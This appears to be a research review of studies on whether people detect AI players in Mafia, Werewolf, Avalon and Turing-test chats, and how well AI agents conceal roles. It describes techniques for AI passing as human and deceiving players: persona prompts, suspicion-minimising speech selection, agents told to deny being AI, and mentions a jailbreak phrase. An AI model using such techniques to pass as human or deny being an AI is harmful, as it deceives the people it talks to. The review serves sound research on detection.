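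Two of the researchers later read the full transcripts without time pressure and judged who was an AI. They were right 91.9 per cent of the time for the first day and 92.3 per cent for the second. The task had therefore not become noticeably easier for careful readers, which supports the idea that the pupils had improved. But all the pupils had both the extra practice and the new doubles, so it is unclear how much they would have improved against unchanged doubles.

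The chat gives a better idea of what the pupils learned. On the first day, many suspected anyone with good spelling and grammar, so they voted out human players who wrote carefully. One pupil admitted removing two people in the first game, one for spamming and one for "talking like an AI". Slang was sometimes a better clue, because the doubles got it slightly wrong; one pupil said that nobody had used "fam" in about three years.

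By the second day, pupils were more likely to ask about things that the machines could not know. One asked what colour the wall was, and another asked for a full last name. A third asked an AI double how many people were in the chat, and it answered six, although every pupil knew that only three of the players were people. The share of messages that used such information rose from 3 to 15 per cent, the share that coordinated votes rose from 13 to 24 per cent, and the share that were random or chaotic fell from 38 to 9 per cent.

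Pupils also learned to exploit how quickly the AI doubles replied. The doubles were often first to answer the icebreaker, so one pupil told the others not to answer questions, which would make any player who replied stand out. Tricks like this only work if all the pupils agree to them, and a double that read the instruction in the chat could in principle follow it too.

Much of this may not help outside the classroom. The wall question works because the pupils are in the same room, and friends can test each other on shared memories, which strangers in a group chat cannot do. A general habit of asking for something only the real person would know is more likely to carry over. Schumacher and colleagues did not test the pupils in any other setting.

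The Turing Game offers some further evidence that certain people are better than others at spotting the AI. Lewandowski and colleagues gave every player a score based on their past wins and losses, then recalculated the bots' results using only games between two players with more wins than losses. The win rate of one bot, AllTalker, fell from 25 to 12 per cent. This may reflect practice, but the result would be the same if those players had been good detectors from the start or had been lucky. To measure learning, the researchers would need to follow the same people from their first game to their last.

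### Rooms with an unknown number of AIs

Unlike players in the other games, those in TuringHotel, the experiment in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, did not know how many AI players there were. A program placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in rooms of four as they became available. The members of each room chatted for three minutes without a set topic, and then everyone, including the agents, had to say which of the others were human.

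The paper reports that people were right 72.1 per cent of the time, counting an answer as correct only if it named every human and nobody else. With three other players in the room, there are eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Corrected for guessing, accuracy would be 0.68, about the same as in The Turing Game.

Other figures in the paper make this scoring rule hard to believe. Only half of the players whom people called human were human, and people found only 66 per cent of the humans. The researchers also report a separate accuracy for each of the four language models, which makes little sense if a single answer covers a whole room containing several models. The 72.1 per cent is more likely to be the share of individual labels that were correct.

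If most of the labels are for AI players, accuracy is a poor guide to how well people did. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels, 279 are for human players. People correctly call 184 of them human and miss the other 95. Only half of their "human" labels are right, so they also call 184 AIs human. That makes 279 mistakes and 721 correct labels. Someone who called every player an AI without reading anything would also make 279 mistakes.

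People did have some ability to tell them apart, however. On the same figures, they judged 66 per cent of the humans to be human, but only 26 per cent of the AI players. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, close to Karim's score in the earlier example. One chart in the paper treats AI players rather than humans as the group to find, but d′ would be the same either way.

The AI agents were also fairly easy to spot. The researchers gave them general-purpose prompts that did not mention TuringHotel. One prompt described a 62-year-old librarian and told the model to be formal and provide timelines and references, which is unusual in a three-minute chat. People averaged 5.3 words per message, and the agents averaged more than three times as many. Each agent also sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents.

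Larger models were no harder to detect in TuringHotel. People were most accurate, at 74 per cent, against gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the four models, and least accurate, at 64 per cent, against Qwen2.5-14B. This does not contradict the Mafia result, because the models differed in their prompts as well as their size. The study had 17 participants, 13 of them from computing, and with so few people the gaps between models may also be due to chance.

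The AI agents judged less accurately than the people, at 46.9 per cent, and tended to call other machines human. Schumacher and colleagues found something similar when they gave DoppelBot transcripts to three language models. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, while a program that answered "human" every time would score 0.65. At least for models of this size, being able to write like a person did not mean being able to recognise other machines.

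### The results side by side

The table's chance rates apply to the first vote in DoppelBot and only to decided games in The Turing Game. The DoppelBot figures include votes for a pupil's own double. For TuringHotel, the table shows both possible scoring rules, and the chance rate under the second assumes a coin toss for each player. The corrected accuracies do not adjust for differences in time, motivation or how much the AI wrote.

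| Game | Model | Group | Chance rate | Accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, 21 games | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 players on average, one AI | 14.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Mafia, 12 games | Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 players on average, one AI | 15.6% | 14.9% | −0.01 |
| DoppelBot, day 1 | gpt-4o-mini | Three pupils, three AIs | 60% | 79.3% | 0.48 |
| DoppelBot, day 2 | gpt-4o-mini, with more personal information | Three pupils, three AIs | 60% | 86.7% | 0.67 |
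| The Turing Game | Three bots, models not named | Two people, one AI | 25% (both people right) | 76.1% | 0.68 |
| TuringHotel, whole answer correct | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5 14B and 7B, Dolphin 3.0 8B | Four players, number of AIs unknown | 12.5% | 72.1% | 0.68 |
| TuringHotel, each label scored separately | Same four models | Four players, number of AIs unknown | 50% | 72.1% | 0.44 |

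## What makes an AI player easier or harder to spot

The games in the table differ in too many ways to show why people spotted some AI players easily and others hardly at all. Turing tests and group-chat experiments are more useful here because researchers have run them with different prompts, time limits, judges and degrees of disclosure. However, none of them is a game of Mafia or Avalon, and several of the comparisons below are between studies that also differ in other ways.

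### Giving the model a character

A prompt that describes what kind of person to imitate can make a model much harder to spot. Jones and Bergen (2026, first posted in 2025) tested this in 1,023 games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators had up to five minutes to tell a person from a program, with both chats open on a split screen. The participants were psychology students at UC San Diego or workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

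The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, recent news and some facts that the human participants would know. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows each program's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

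| Program | Prompt | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules, no model | 18% | 27% |

In the two groups combined, GPT-4.5's win rate was 73 per cent with the persona prompt and 36 per cent without it, while Llama's was 56 per cent with it and 38 per cent without. The same interrogators questioned models with and without the persona prompt, so the prompt very likely caused the difference. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

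Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the result shows what a well-chosen character can do. Other characters may not help, and the formal librarian in TuringHotel probably made the model easier to spot. Bergen said in UC San Diego's announcement of the study that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73 per cent of the time, a chance-corrected accuracy of −0.46. This is far enough below chance to show that they could tell GPT-4.5 from the human but drew the wrong conclusion about which was which. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, which real people do not always fit. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

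Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, are sceptical of such prompts. They liken the ones in an earlier test by Jones and Bergen to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its mistakes. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain a machine's success in a side-by-side test, because it has to seem more human than an actual person. They concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The dispute matters for what the Turing test can show about intelligence, but much less for a game of Mafia, where an agent escapes notice whether the other players believe its character or just excuse its mistakes.

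### Shared knowledge and better questions

Across all six programs, the students correctly identified the person in 61 per cent of games, while the online workers did so in only 47 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The model also had a little local knowledge, because the prompt used in the students' games listed the current psychology courses.

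The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The students did better with all but one of the types of question that Jones and Bergen compared, which suggests that campus questions were not the only reason for their advantage. They were also younger than the online workers, with an average age of 21 against 39, and asked more logic and maths questions. Shared knowledge probably helped them, as it did the DoppelBot pupils who asked about the colour of the wall, but they still chose GPT-4.5, the best program, as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

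Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. Their messages seem to have mattered more. Most made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have learned from a lot of text on both. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model abandon its prompt, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

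### Two minutes or no time limit

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test of this kind, an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for only two minutes with one partner, either another player or a bot, and then guessed which it was. Messages could have at most 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and had made-up life stories and typing delays. Some would leave the chat if a player was offensive.

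Players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent when the partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a bot. They answered "bot" for 60 per cent of the bots but only 27 per cent of the people, so they had a moderate ability to tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.87) and some reluctance to answer "bot". Jannai and colleagues describe the 60 per cent figure as not much higher than chance, which understates the players' ability.

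Temtsin and colleagues, who first posted their study in January 2025, obtained a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each interrogator used two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. They could take as long as they liked, and took 14 minutes on average. Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine, which puts the true rate between about 86 and 99.5 per cent.

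In a companion game, interrogators had to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman. Only 16 of 37 were right, although they took 24 minutes on average. People from the same university, equally free to ask questions, were therefore no better than chance at detecting a human impostor, so something about GPT-4-Turbo itself must have allowed interrogators to identify it.

The 60 per cent in *Human or Not?* and the 97 per cent at Canterbury are compatible, because the two tests differed in much more than the time limit. One difference is that the Canterbury interrogators could compare a person and a machine side by side, and knew that there was one of each. Signal detection theory predicts how much this should help:

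expected accuracy side by side = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 0.87, the formula implies that seeing a bot and a person together would have raised the accuracy of *Human or Not?* players from 68 per cent to about 73 per cent, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Temtsin and colleagues think short time limits may explain the earlier successes of language models. Jones and Bergen's longer test suggests that extra time for questions is not enough to expose the models. They had 205 online workers play 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes, slightly longer than the Canterbury average. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues respond that the models won by less than in the five-minute games, so a still longer game might change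 the outcome. Llama's win rate with online workers fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in nine. Temtsin and colleagues found no effect of duration on accuracy in their own games, but only one answer about the machine was wrong, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

The prompt is a more likely reason. Temtsin and colleagues' prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. Even in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona about 79 per cent of the time, and students did so 83 per cent of the time. A weak prompt, a few more minutes and a shared campus could plausibly account for the rest. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give a model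 the persona prompt and remove the time limit.

### Asking questions or only reading the answers

Someone who reads a conversation afterwards can't choose the questions, as an interrogator can. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using 500 conversations from an earlier Turing test in which one person questioned one witness. 109 students each read 50 transcripts and judged whether the witness was a person or a program, a setup the researchers call a displaced Turing test.

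The readers were right 48.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, whereas the original questioners had judged 64.8 per cent of the same witnesses correctly. Readers did worst with the most convincing version of GPT-4, which they took for a person 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for real people. The questioners had judged this version correctly about half the time, because Rathi and colleagues had picked equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts for it.

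Although the questioners came from social media and the readers were students, Rathi and colleagues think that reading is harder in itself. The readers did about as well as the questioners at judging people and ELIZA, and did worse only on the GPT models. Careless readers should have done worse on everything. Oddly, the readers were less accurate with longer transcripts. The questioners could stop as soon as they felt sure, so a short conversation may often have contained something that gave the witness away.

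Rathi and colleagues also ran an inverted test, in which language models judged the transcripts. GPT-4 was right 36.4 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4 per cent. GPT-4 improved to 58 per cent when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts. A statistical measure called curvature, which compares how predictable a text is with how predictable slightly altered versions of it are, was right 69 per cent of the time, more often than any human or AI judge. But the researchers chose its cut-off point using the same transcripts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

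Spectators and silent players, like people reading a transcript, depend on others to question the AI. If nobody asks it an awkward question, they will not see it fail to answer. Silent players have some advantages over readers, because they can see how quickly each reply arrives and can speak up at any time. Practice may make up for a reader's disadvantages, since the two DoppelBot researchers were right about 92 per cent of the time from transcripts alone, but they knew the game far better than a casual spectator would. A study that relies on ordinary readers may make an agent look harder to detect than it was for the people who played with it.

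### Teammates nobody was looking for

The judges in all these tests knew they might be dealing with a machine. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people from Prolific into teams of three without telling them that some teammates might be AI. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI agents. Each team chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking 12 items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in the snow, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing the plot of a film.

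About every 25 seconds, each agent's program checked the chat and had a 50% chance of posting a message. The prompts called for casual language, occasional lower case, small mistakes and no admission of being an AI. Each agent was designed to be either supportive or contrarian. At the end, people labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

People recognised 30.8 per cent of the AI teammates, took 52.4 per cent for human and were unsure about the rest. They also called 27.6 per cent of their human teammates AI. These two rates give a d′ of 0.09, about a tenth of that in *Human or Not?*. The rates differ by 3.2 percentage points, but the margin of error is more than four points even if every judgement was independent. The figures are therefore compatible with people having no ability to detect the AI, as well as with the "limited ability" that Yan and colleagues describe. The 2026 study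 by Yan, Jin and colleagues found nearly the same rates.

We cannot tell from this experiment how much difference a warning would have made, because none of the teams knew about the AI. Participants also did not expect the question about AI and had to answer it from memory. The teams were working together on a shared task rather than playing a social deduction game, so nobody had a secret role or anything to gain from doubting a teammate. Werewolf players check one another's messages for signs of dishonesty, so they would probably notice more of an agent's oddities, even without a warning.

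Contrarian agents still made people feel less safe about speaking up, and a supportive agent improved the quality of discussion in teams with two people. These effects remained when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well people had detected the AI.

### People mistaken for machines

Well over half of the judgements about human teammates in that experiment came from teams with no AI in them. People on these teams mistook human teammates for AI after a friendly ten-minute chat that had given them no reason for suspicion.

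In a group, even a modest false-alarm rate means that most accusations are against humans. Suppose that in an eight-player game with one AI, players judge one another as accurately as people did in *Human or Not?*. Each person would correctly identify the AI 60 per cent of the time and mistake each of the six other people for an AI 27 per cent of the time. On average, each person would make 0.6 correct accusations and 1.6 false ones, so almost three-quarters of accusations would be against humans. In Mafia, a mistake like this that leads to a vote may eliminate a villager while the mafia survive.

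Some players of *Human or Not?* imitated bots on purpose, so its 27 per cent overstates how often people mistake someone acting naturally for a bot. People who write carefully are at particular risk. The DoppelBot pupils, for example, voted out classmates with good spelling. Yet good spelling is not a reliable clue. In chats where someone commented on spelling, players of *Human or Not?* identified only 54.7 per cent of the bots, compared with 60 per cent overall, perhaps because the designers had given some bots deliberate mistakes.

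After the three-party tests, Jones said in UC San Diego's announcement that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The advice is sensible, but by itself it would only change people's response bias, so they would also wrongly accuse more humans. Outside a game, someone wrongly accused may have no good way to prove they are human, since a well-prompted model would also deny being an AI.

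### Studying people who do not know

Jones and Bergen argue that the worst harms from language models are likely to occur where people do not realise they are talking to one. A game in which players are told that an AI is taking part cannot measure that situation, because they know from the start what to look for.

Undisclosed play requires researchers to deceive the people they study. Yan and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, and their participants consented to what was presented as an online collaboration activity. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and the reasons for it, and offered support. They report no complaints, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because few people would bother to complain about a short paid task that was already over. The researchers also prompted the agents to deflect if somebody asked whether they were AI, for example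 with "lol, nope, just me here". The contrarian agents made people less comfortable speaking in their teams, which participants had not agreed to either.

Mafia players accept that others will lie to them about their roles, but that doesn't mean they accept lies about whether the other players are people. Eckhaus and colleagues therefore told everyone about the AI, whereas Rahimirad and colleagues concealed their GRAIL agents. A reasonable compromise is to tell players that an AI may or may not take part, as *Human or Not?* in effect did. Players can then give meaningful consent without knowing whether they are playing with an AI, though they will be more watchful than people in an ordinary chat. If even that would spoil the experiment, researchers could ask people beforehand to let the study withhold some information, and allow them to withdraw their data once they know what it was.

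### What happens in a game of Mafia

A typical mixed game combines some conditions that make detection easier with others that make it harder. In Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games, players knew that exactly one of them was an AI, which made detection easier. But they focused mostly on finding the mafia, so on many turns they were more like Rathi and colleagues' readers than like interrogators.

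Other conditions make the agent harder to spot. Code names hide who is who, so players can't easily test one another on shared memories. The prompt instructs the agent to match the other players' casual style. Players mostly discuss who is guilty, so the agent rarely has to sustain a life story, and a short accusation is much easier to write convincingly than an answer about one's childhood.

Players can judge only what the agent writes, so a long game can still give them little to judge. In a Turing test, the witness writes half of each conversation, but in a Mafia game with eight players, an agent that takes an equal share writes only an eighth of the messages. The larger of the two Mafia agents sent about five messages per game, roughly as many as a bot in *Human or Not?* sent in two minutes.

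## Do AI players hide their role from people better than human players do?

No study has shown that language-model agents hide their role from people better than other people do. In the largest test with human players, an AI werewolf won about as often as a human one, and in two other studies AI players did worse. The main claim that AI players are better liars comes from games in which people and AI never played together and another language model was the judge. An AI player that passes for a person may still be a poor werewolf, because messages that look human can give away its team.

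### Lies borrowed from people

*Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) describes Deep Wolf, an early program that played Werewolf with people in everyday language. This version of the game has five players: a werewolf, a seer, two villagers and a betrayer. The betrayer wins with the werewolf but looks like a villager to the seer. The betrayer and the werewolf don't know each other's identity at the start.

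Deep Wolf chose each message from a list of about 100 lines for its role, all written by people in earlier games. A small language model that the researchers had trained on 32 of those games estimated the chance of winning after each line, and the program sent the line with the highest estimate. It could therefore reuse a lie that had worked for someone else but not make up a new one.

Deep Wolf won 29 per cent of its games as the werewolf, while the people in the same set of games won 52 per cent of theirs. It did about as well as them as the betrayer (44 per cent against 45) and as a villager (56 against 55), but much worse as the seer (25 against 60).

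The 52 per cent overstates how well the human werewolves hid, because Deep Wolf was playing another role in all of those games. Human werewolves won three games in four when Deep Wolf was the seer, but only about 44 per cent when it was the betrayer or a villager. With roles dealt evenly, those rates average 52 per cent. The researchers also collected 48 games without Deep Wolf, and the werewolf won 41 per cent of them, which is a fairer comparison.

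Shibata and colleagues call Deep Wolf significantly worse than people as the werewolf, but they don't give the number of games. A win rate of 0.29 could mean two wins in seven games or four in 14. Even with 14 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 55 per cent.

The paper also includes the record of a game that Deep Wolf won as the werewolf without staying hidden. On the first day, Deep Wolf claims to be a villager. One of the real villagers finds it suspicious and votes against it, but the group votes that villager out. The next morning, the seer announces that Deep Wolf is the werewolf. Only three players are left, and the third is the human betrayer, who admits it and proposes that the two of them outvote the seer. They do, and Deep Wolf wins even though everyone left in the game knew its role.

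### One AI werewolf among six people

The largest test with people is in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, by Zelai Xu and colleagues. The game has two werewolves, three villagers, a seer and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. During the day, players speak in turn and then vote.

Xu and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of language models, which often reason well but then act on habit. When they had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it concluded every time that it should choose at random, yet it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, an agent that relied on the model alone clearly favored killing Player 0 on the first night, which a doctor could exploit by always protecting Player 0.

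Their agent decides what to do in three steps:

1. **Working out the roles.** The language model sorts what it has seen into facts, probable truths and probable lies. It guesses each player's role and rates their reliability from 1 to 10.
2. **Writing several options.** The model proposes a number of different moves. For a speech, it writes one option at a time and sees the earlier ones, so that it can try another strategy. A werewolf's options might include claiming to be the seer, accusing a quiet villager or defending its partner.
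3. **Choosing one.** A separate, smaller network gives each option a probability, and the agent picks accordingly. This network learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it played many games and came to favour the kinds of choices that had led to wins. Its opponents were copies of itself, earlier versions of itself and language-model agents with fixed styles of play, but never people.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 160 people to play ten games in a row with either six copies of the trained agent or other people. The table shows how often the seventh player, a person or an AI, won when the other six were people. The first agent used only the role-deduction step and then wrote a single move.

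| Role of the seventh player | Agent with role deduction only | Agent with all three steps | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 54% | 67% | 66% |
| Villagers' side | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| Overall | 42% | 52% | 52% |

The overall figures weight both sides equally, although a player assigned a random role would be a werewolf in only two games out of seven.

The full agent did almost exactly as well as a person in either role. Each figure is an average over 100 games, so the one-point difference between the AI and human werewolves has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The margin is probably larger because the same people played ten games in a row. The result is consistent with the researchers' description of "human-level performance", but also with an agent noticeably better or worse than people. Against six copies of the trained agent, a human werewolf won 67 per cent of games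 and the trained agent won 70 per cent, so people misled AI villagers about as well as another AI did.

It is hard to say how much of this was lying. The second and third steps raised the werewolf's win rate by 13 points, a gap that chance would produce about six times in 100. But these steps also governed whom the agent killed and whom it voted for. For example, the trained agent spread its first-night kills almost evenly, which makes a werewolf harder to stop even if it misleads no one in conversation. A program can also win hidden-role games without lying in words. DeepRole, the Avalon program that sent no messages, consistently outperformed people as a teammate and as an opponent in more than 4,000 rounds, according to MIT News.

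The human players also knew which player was the AI, which may have lowered or raised its win rate.

### A person and an AI on the same team

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, suggests the opposite. People played Avalon on a website in three randomised conditions that differed in how many Evil players were AI agents. Evil teams with AI members did far worse than all-human ones, and teams that paired a person with an AI did worst.

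Evil pairs of one human and one AI did worst, and poor coordination is a more likely explanation than the AI being a bad liar. Under the usual rules, Evil players can't talk privately, so each has to guess what the other will do. If bad lying were the cause, two AI players would probably have done worse than a mixed pair.

If both Evil players in a five-player game join a quest of three and only one chooses failure, the others learn only that at least one of the three is Evil, which leaves nine of the ten possible Evil pairs. If both choose failure, only three pairs remain, and the Good player on the quest knows at once who both Evil players are. Two people might each expect the more experienced player to choose failure, and two copies of the same model may reason alike, but a person and a model have less basis for predicting each other's choice.

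The AI werewolf in Xu and colleagues' games also had a human partner, yet it won as often as a person would have. Werewolves have an easier job, though, because they choose a victim together every night, and the agent could see its partner's choice. Mixed pairs may therefore do well when the rules let them coordinate in secret and badly otherwise, but nobody has compared the two kinds of rule with the same agent and the same people.

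An AI may also lie convincingly and still lose through bad decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models with rule-based programs and human games in Secret Hitler, another game with a hidden minority. It found a gap between how well the models talked and how deep their strategy went. If the same is true in Avalon, some of the defeats in *Secret Robot* came from badly timed failures and votes, and are weak evidence of whether people believed the AI.

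### An agent designed to avoid suspicion

Votes against a player are a more direct measure of how well they hid their role than wins are. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent designed to attract as little suspicion as possible. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which lasts one night and one day. One of the five players is the werewolf, and the villagers win if the werewolf is among those with the most votes.

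MultiMind keeps an estimate of how strongly each player suspects every other player. Before it speaks, it searches through possible statements, such as supporting one player and accusing another, and predicts how each would change those estimates. It scores each statement by

score = −(sum of the other players' suspicion of MultiMind)

and picks the highest score. If the other four players think it is the werewolf with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 1.2. A statement that would bring the sum down to 0.9 therefore beats one that would leave it at 1.1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then puts the chosen statement into words. People played by voice and on camera, and the program estimated their emotions from their tone and expression. The agent's own supposed emotions appeared as labels next to its text.

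In 400 games between AI agents, MultiMind received an average of 1.05 votes per game as the werewolf, compared with 1.20 to 1.44 for the four rival agents, and won 71 per cent. In a test with people, eight volunteers played ten games each, always with four AI players drawn from the same five types of agent. MultiMind received an average of 0.87 votes per game and won 42 per cent, while the human players received 0.90 votes and won 40 per cent.

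The AI's apparent narrow win comes from comparing votes by different judges. Each game had only one person, so every vote against a human player came from an AI. The votes that people cast are more relevant. Each volunteer had four AI players to choose from, so an agent would receive 0.25 human votes per game if people voted at random. MultiMind received 0.19 and the simplest agent 0.32. If the program drew the agents evenly, each took about 64 seats, and MultiMind received about 12 human votes compared with the 16 expected from random voting, a shortfall that could easily be luck.

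Zhang and colleagues also report the results of these games for all roles combined. With one werewolf among five players, MultiMind would have been the werewolf in only about 13 of its 64 seats. Most of the votes it avoided were therefore votes against an innocent player, which it could avoid without lying.

*Human vs LLM* (Tinke and von Mentlen, 2025) reports that GPT-4o beat people in 63.5 per cent of 85 games of Guess vs. AI, in which players ask questions to identify a target. The model needed nine questions and people needed 17. These results show that GPT-4o was efficient at working out an answer, but they don't measure how well it can conceal one.

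### A language model as the judge

The claim that AI players lie better than people comes mainly from Kao's comparison of 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read each game once for every day it lasted, seeing a little more each time, and named two suspects. The transcripts left out the roles of eliminated players. The table shows how often at least one suspect was mafia. The last column gives the success rate of guessing at random among the players in the AI games whom the mafia had not killed.

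| Transcript up to | Games between AI agents | Games between people | Guessing, AI games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 52% |

Averaged over all these readings, GPT-4-Turbo found at least one mafia member 52 per cent of the time in the AI games and 59 per cent in the human ones. It found both members 8 per cent of the time in the AI games and 13 per cent in the human ones. Kao concludes that the AI mafia deceived more effectively and describes the result as consistent across the days of the game, although it reverses on the fourth day.

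The gap of six or seven points may be due to chance, and Kao reports no significance test. Even if all the readings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in three. The same game appears up to four times among the readings, so the evidence is even weaker.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. People wrote about 73 messages per game, with six words in each, while the agents wrote about 269 messages with 110 words in each. GPT-4-Turbo therefore had to find the mafia in about 430 words of human chat, or in almost 30,000 words from the agents. Kao concludes that the longer text did not overwhelm the model, because its accuracy rose as it saw more days. But each new day also reveals another victim, who can't be mafia, so even random guesses would have become more accurate. A better test would be to shorten the AI games to the length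 of the human ones, or to have the agents write six-word messages.

### Better lies or fewer clues

Even if the gap is real and length does not explain it, the AI mafia may be no better at lying than the human mafia. A reader of a Mafia game relies heavily on what the villagers do. If the villagers accuse one another instead of the mafia, they mislead the reader, however clumsily the mafia lie.

In the first example Kao prints, GPT-4-Turbo named Ronny as mafia, partly because several other players had voted against him. Ronny was an innocent bystander, so GPT-4-Turbo was repeating a mistake that the AI bystanders who voted against him had already made. Kao attributes the error to the skill of the AI mafia, one of whom, River, had also voted against Ronny. Poor judgement among the AI bystanders would have had the same effect. In the second example, GPT-4-Turbo suspected Elliot because he had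 accused and voted against River. Elliot was innocent and had been right about River, so GPT-4-Turbo misread a good clue.

AI villagers may also make a werewolf harder to identify because they all talk alike. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) includes sample dialogue from a game in which one person plays Werewolf with AI agents. Four of the agents, each running on a different model, give the same opening statement, word for word, about looking at speeches and votes before deciding. One of them is a werewolf, and the only reason the person can't pick it out is that the innocent players sound the same. The match is so exact that the program may have supplied a stock line, so the sample is better as an illustration than as evidence of how models talk.

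*The Werewolf Among Us*, a student project by Jonnalagadda and Jones (2025), compared 163 human games with 19 games between models. The people used a more varied mix of questions, accusations, defences and claims about their roles, while the models mostly called on others to act. This fits the idea that AI games contain fewer clues, but the human games lasted one round and the AI games lasted several, so the rules may explain some of the difference.

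AI werewolves leave some traces of their role in what they say. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) examined statements that language models made in Chinese games of Werewolf, and five AI judges could tell werewolves from villagers better than chance from a single statement. Giving a model a werewolf's identity and goals changed its language even when the public situation stayed the same, but the researchers could not trace the judges' success to deception itself. A werewolf may talk differently simply because it has different goals. One apparent sign of heightened emotion in the werewolves' speech depended almost entirely on how often they used a single Chinese word, *tai*, and had little to do with how emotional people found the statements.

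Kao's comparison is also weak evidence about human judges, who may miss different things than GPT-4-Turbo does. To find out whether GPT-4o's mafia players would mislead people, researchers would have to put them in games with human villagers and compare them with human mafia players in the same position.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because their games have different rules about when players speak. In Xu and colleagues' games, everybody speaks in turn, so the agent never has to decide when to speak, can't attract suspicion by being too quiet or too quick, and has time to compose a complete statement without interruption. Kao suggests that this format may favour AI players. Deep Wolf played in a more open chat but used a crude rule for when to speak, waiting on the first day until three others had spoken. Turn-taking can't be the whole explanation, because Eckhaus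 and colleagues' Mafia agents chose when to write and won about as often as people, although they were mafia in only a handful of games.

The program around the model matters at least as much as the rules. Both agents in Xu and colleagues' comparison reasoned about roles in the same way, but one won 54 per cent of its games as a werewolf and the other 67 per cent. In the games with MultiMind's volunteers, five agents that all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash had win rates from 26 to 42 per cent. A result for one agent therefore can't show how well AI in general hides a role, or even how well that agent's model does. None of the models named in these tests with people was the strongest available by late 2026. A stronger model might lie better, but it would still need a program that lets it choose its timing and coordinate with its partner.

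Human players also vary in skill. In the 48 games that Shibata and colleagues collected without Deep Wolf, some people never won as the werewolf and others won two-thirds of the time, though most of them had the role only a few times. An agent of average skill would look strong compared with the first group and weak compared with the second. The villagers' skill also affects the results, since even a poor lie can work on novices. Xu and colleagues assigned people to their two set-ups at random, which makes it less likely that the better players ended up in one of them. People also played ten games in a row, which gave them a chance to learn the agent's habits. Comparing the first few games with the last few would show whether its lies became less convincing.

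Finally, all these tests are small for what they are meant to measure. If the true win rates were 66 per cent for human werewolves and 76 per cent for an AI, researchers would need more than 300 games with each kind of werewolf to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer games if they asked every villager in private whom they suspect, because each game would then give several answers about the werewolf instead of one result for the whole team.

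### Training a model to protect the werewolf

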